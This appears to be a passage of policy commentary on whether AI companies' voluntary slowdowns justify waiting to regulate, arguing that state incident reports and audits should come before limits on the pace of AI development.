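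Companies have sometimes slowed down without being forced to. In August, Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back without a formal agreement. But Siegler also mentions less flattering explanations, including a shortage of computing power and a wish to control spending before selling shares. A company that slows down for those reasons may speed up again once they no longer apply.

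Waiting was easier to defend if governments spent the time learning how to inspect companies and deciding what would justify a limit, because they could then act quickly when the evidence became clearer. California, New York and Illinois have begun to do this through incident reports and audits, which give officials information without slowing a careful company much. The federal government has done less. Its testing framework is voluntary and was still secret in September, and the draft bills in Congress would override the states that are collecting this information.

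The case for waiting is stronger against limits on the pace of AI development than against inspections. If regulators know too little about frontier AI to restrict it, they have good reason to put inspectors inside the companies now to learn more, but Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028.
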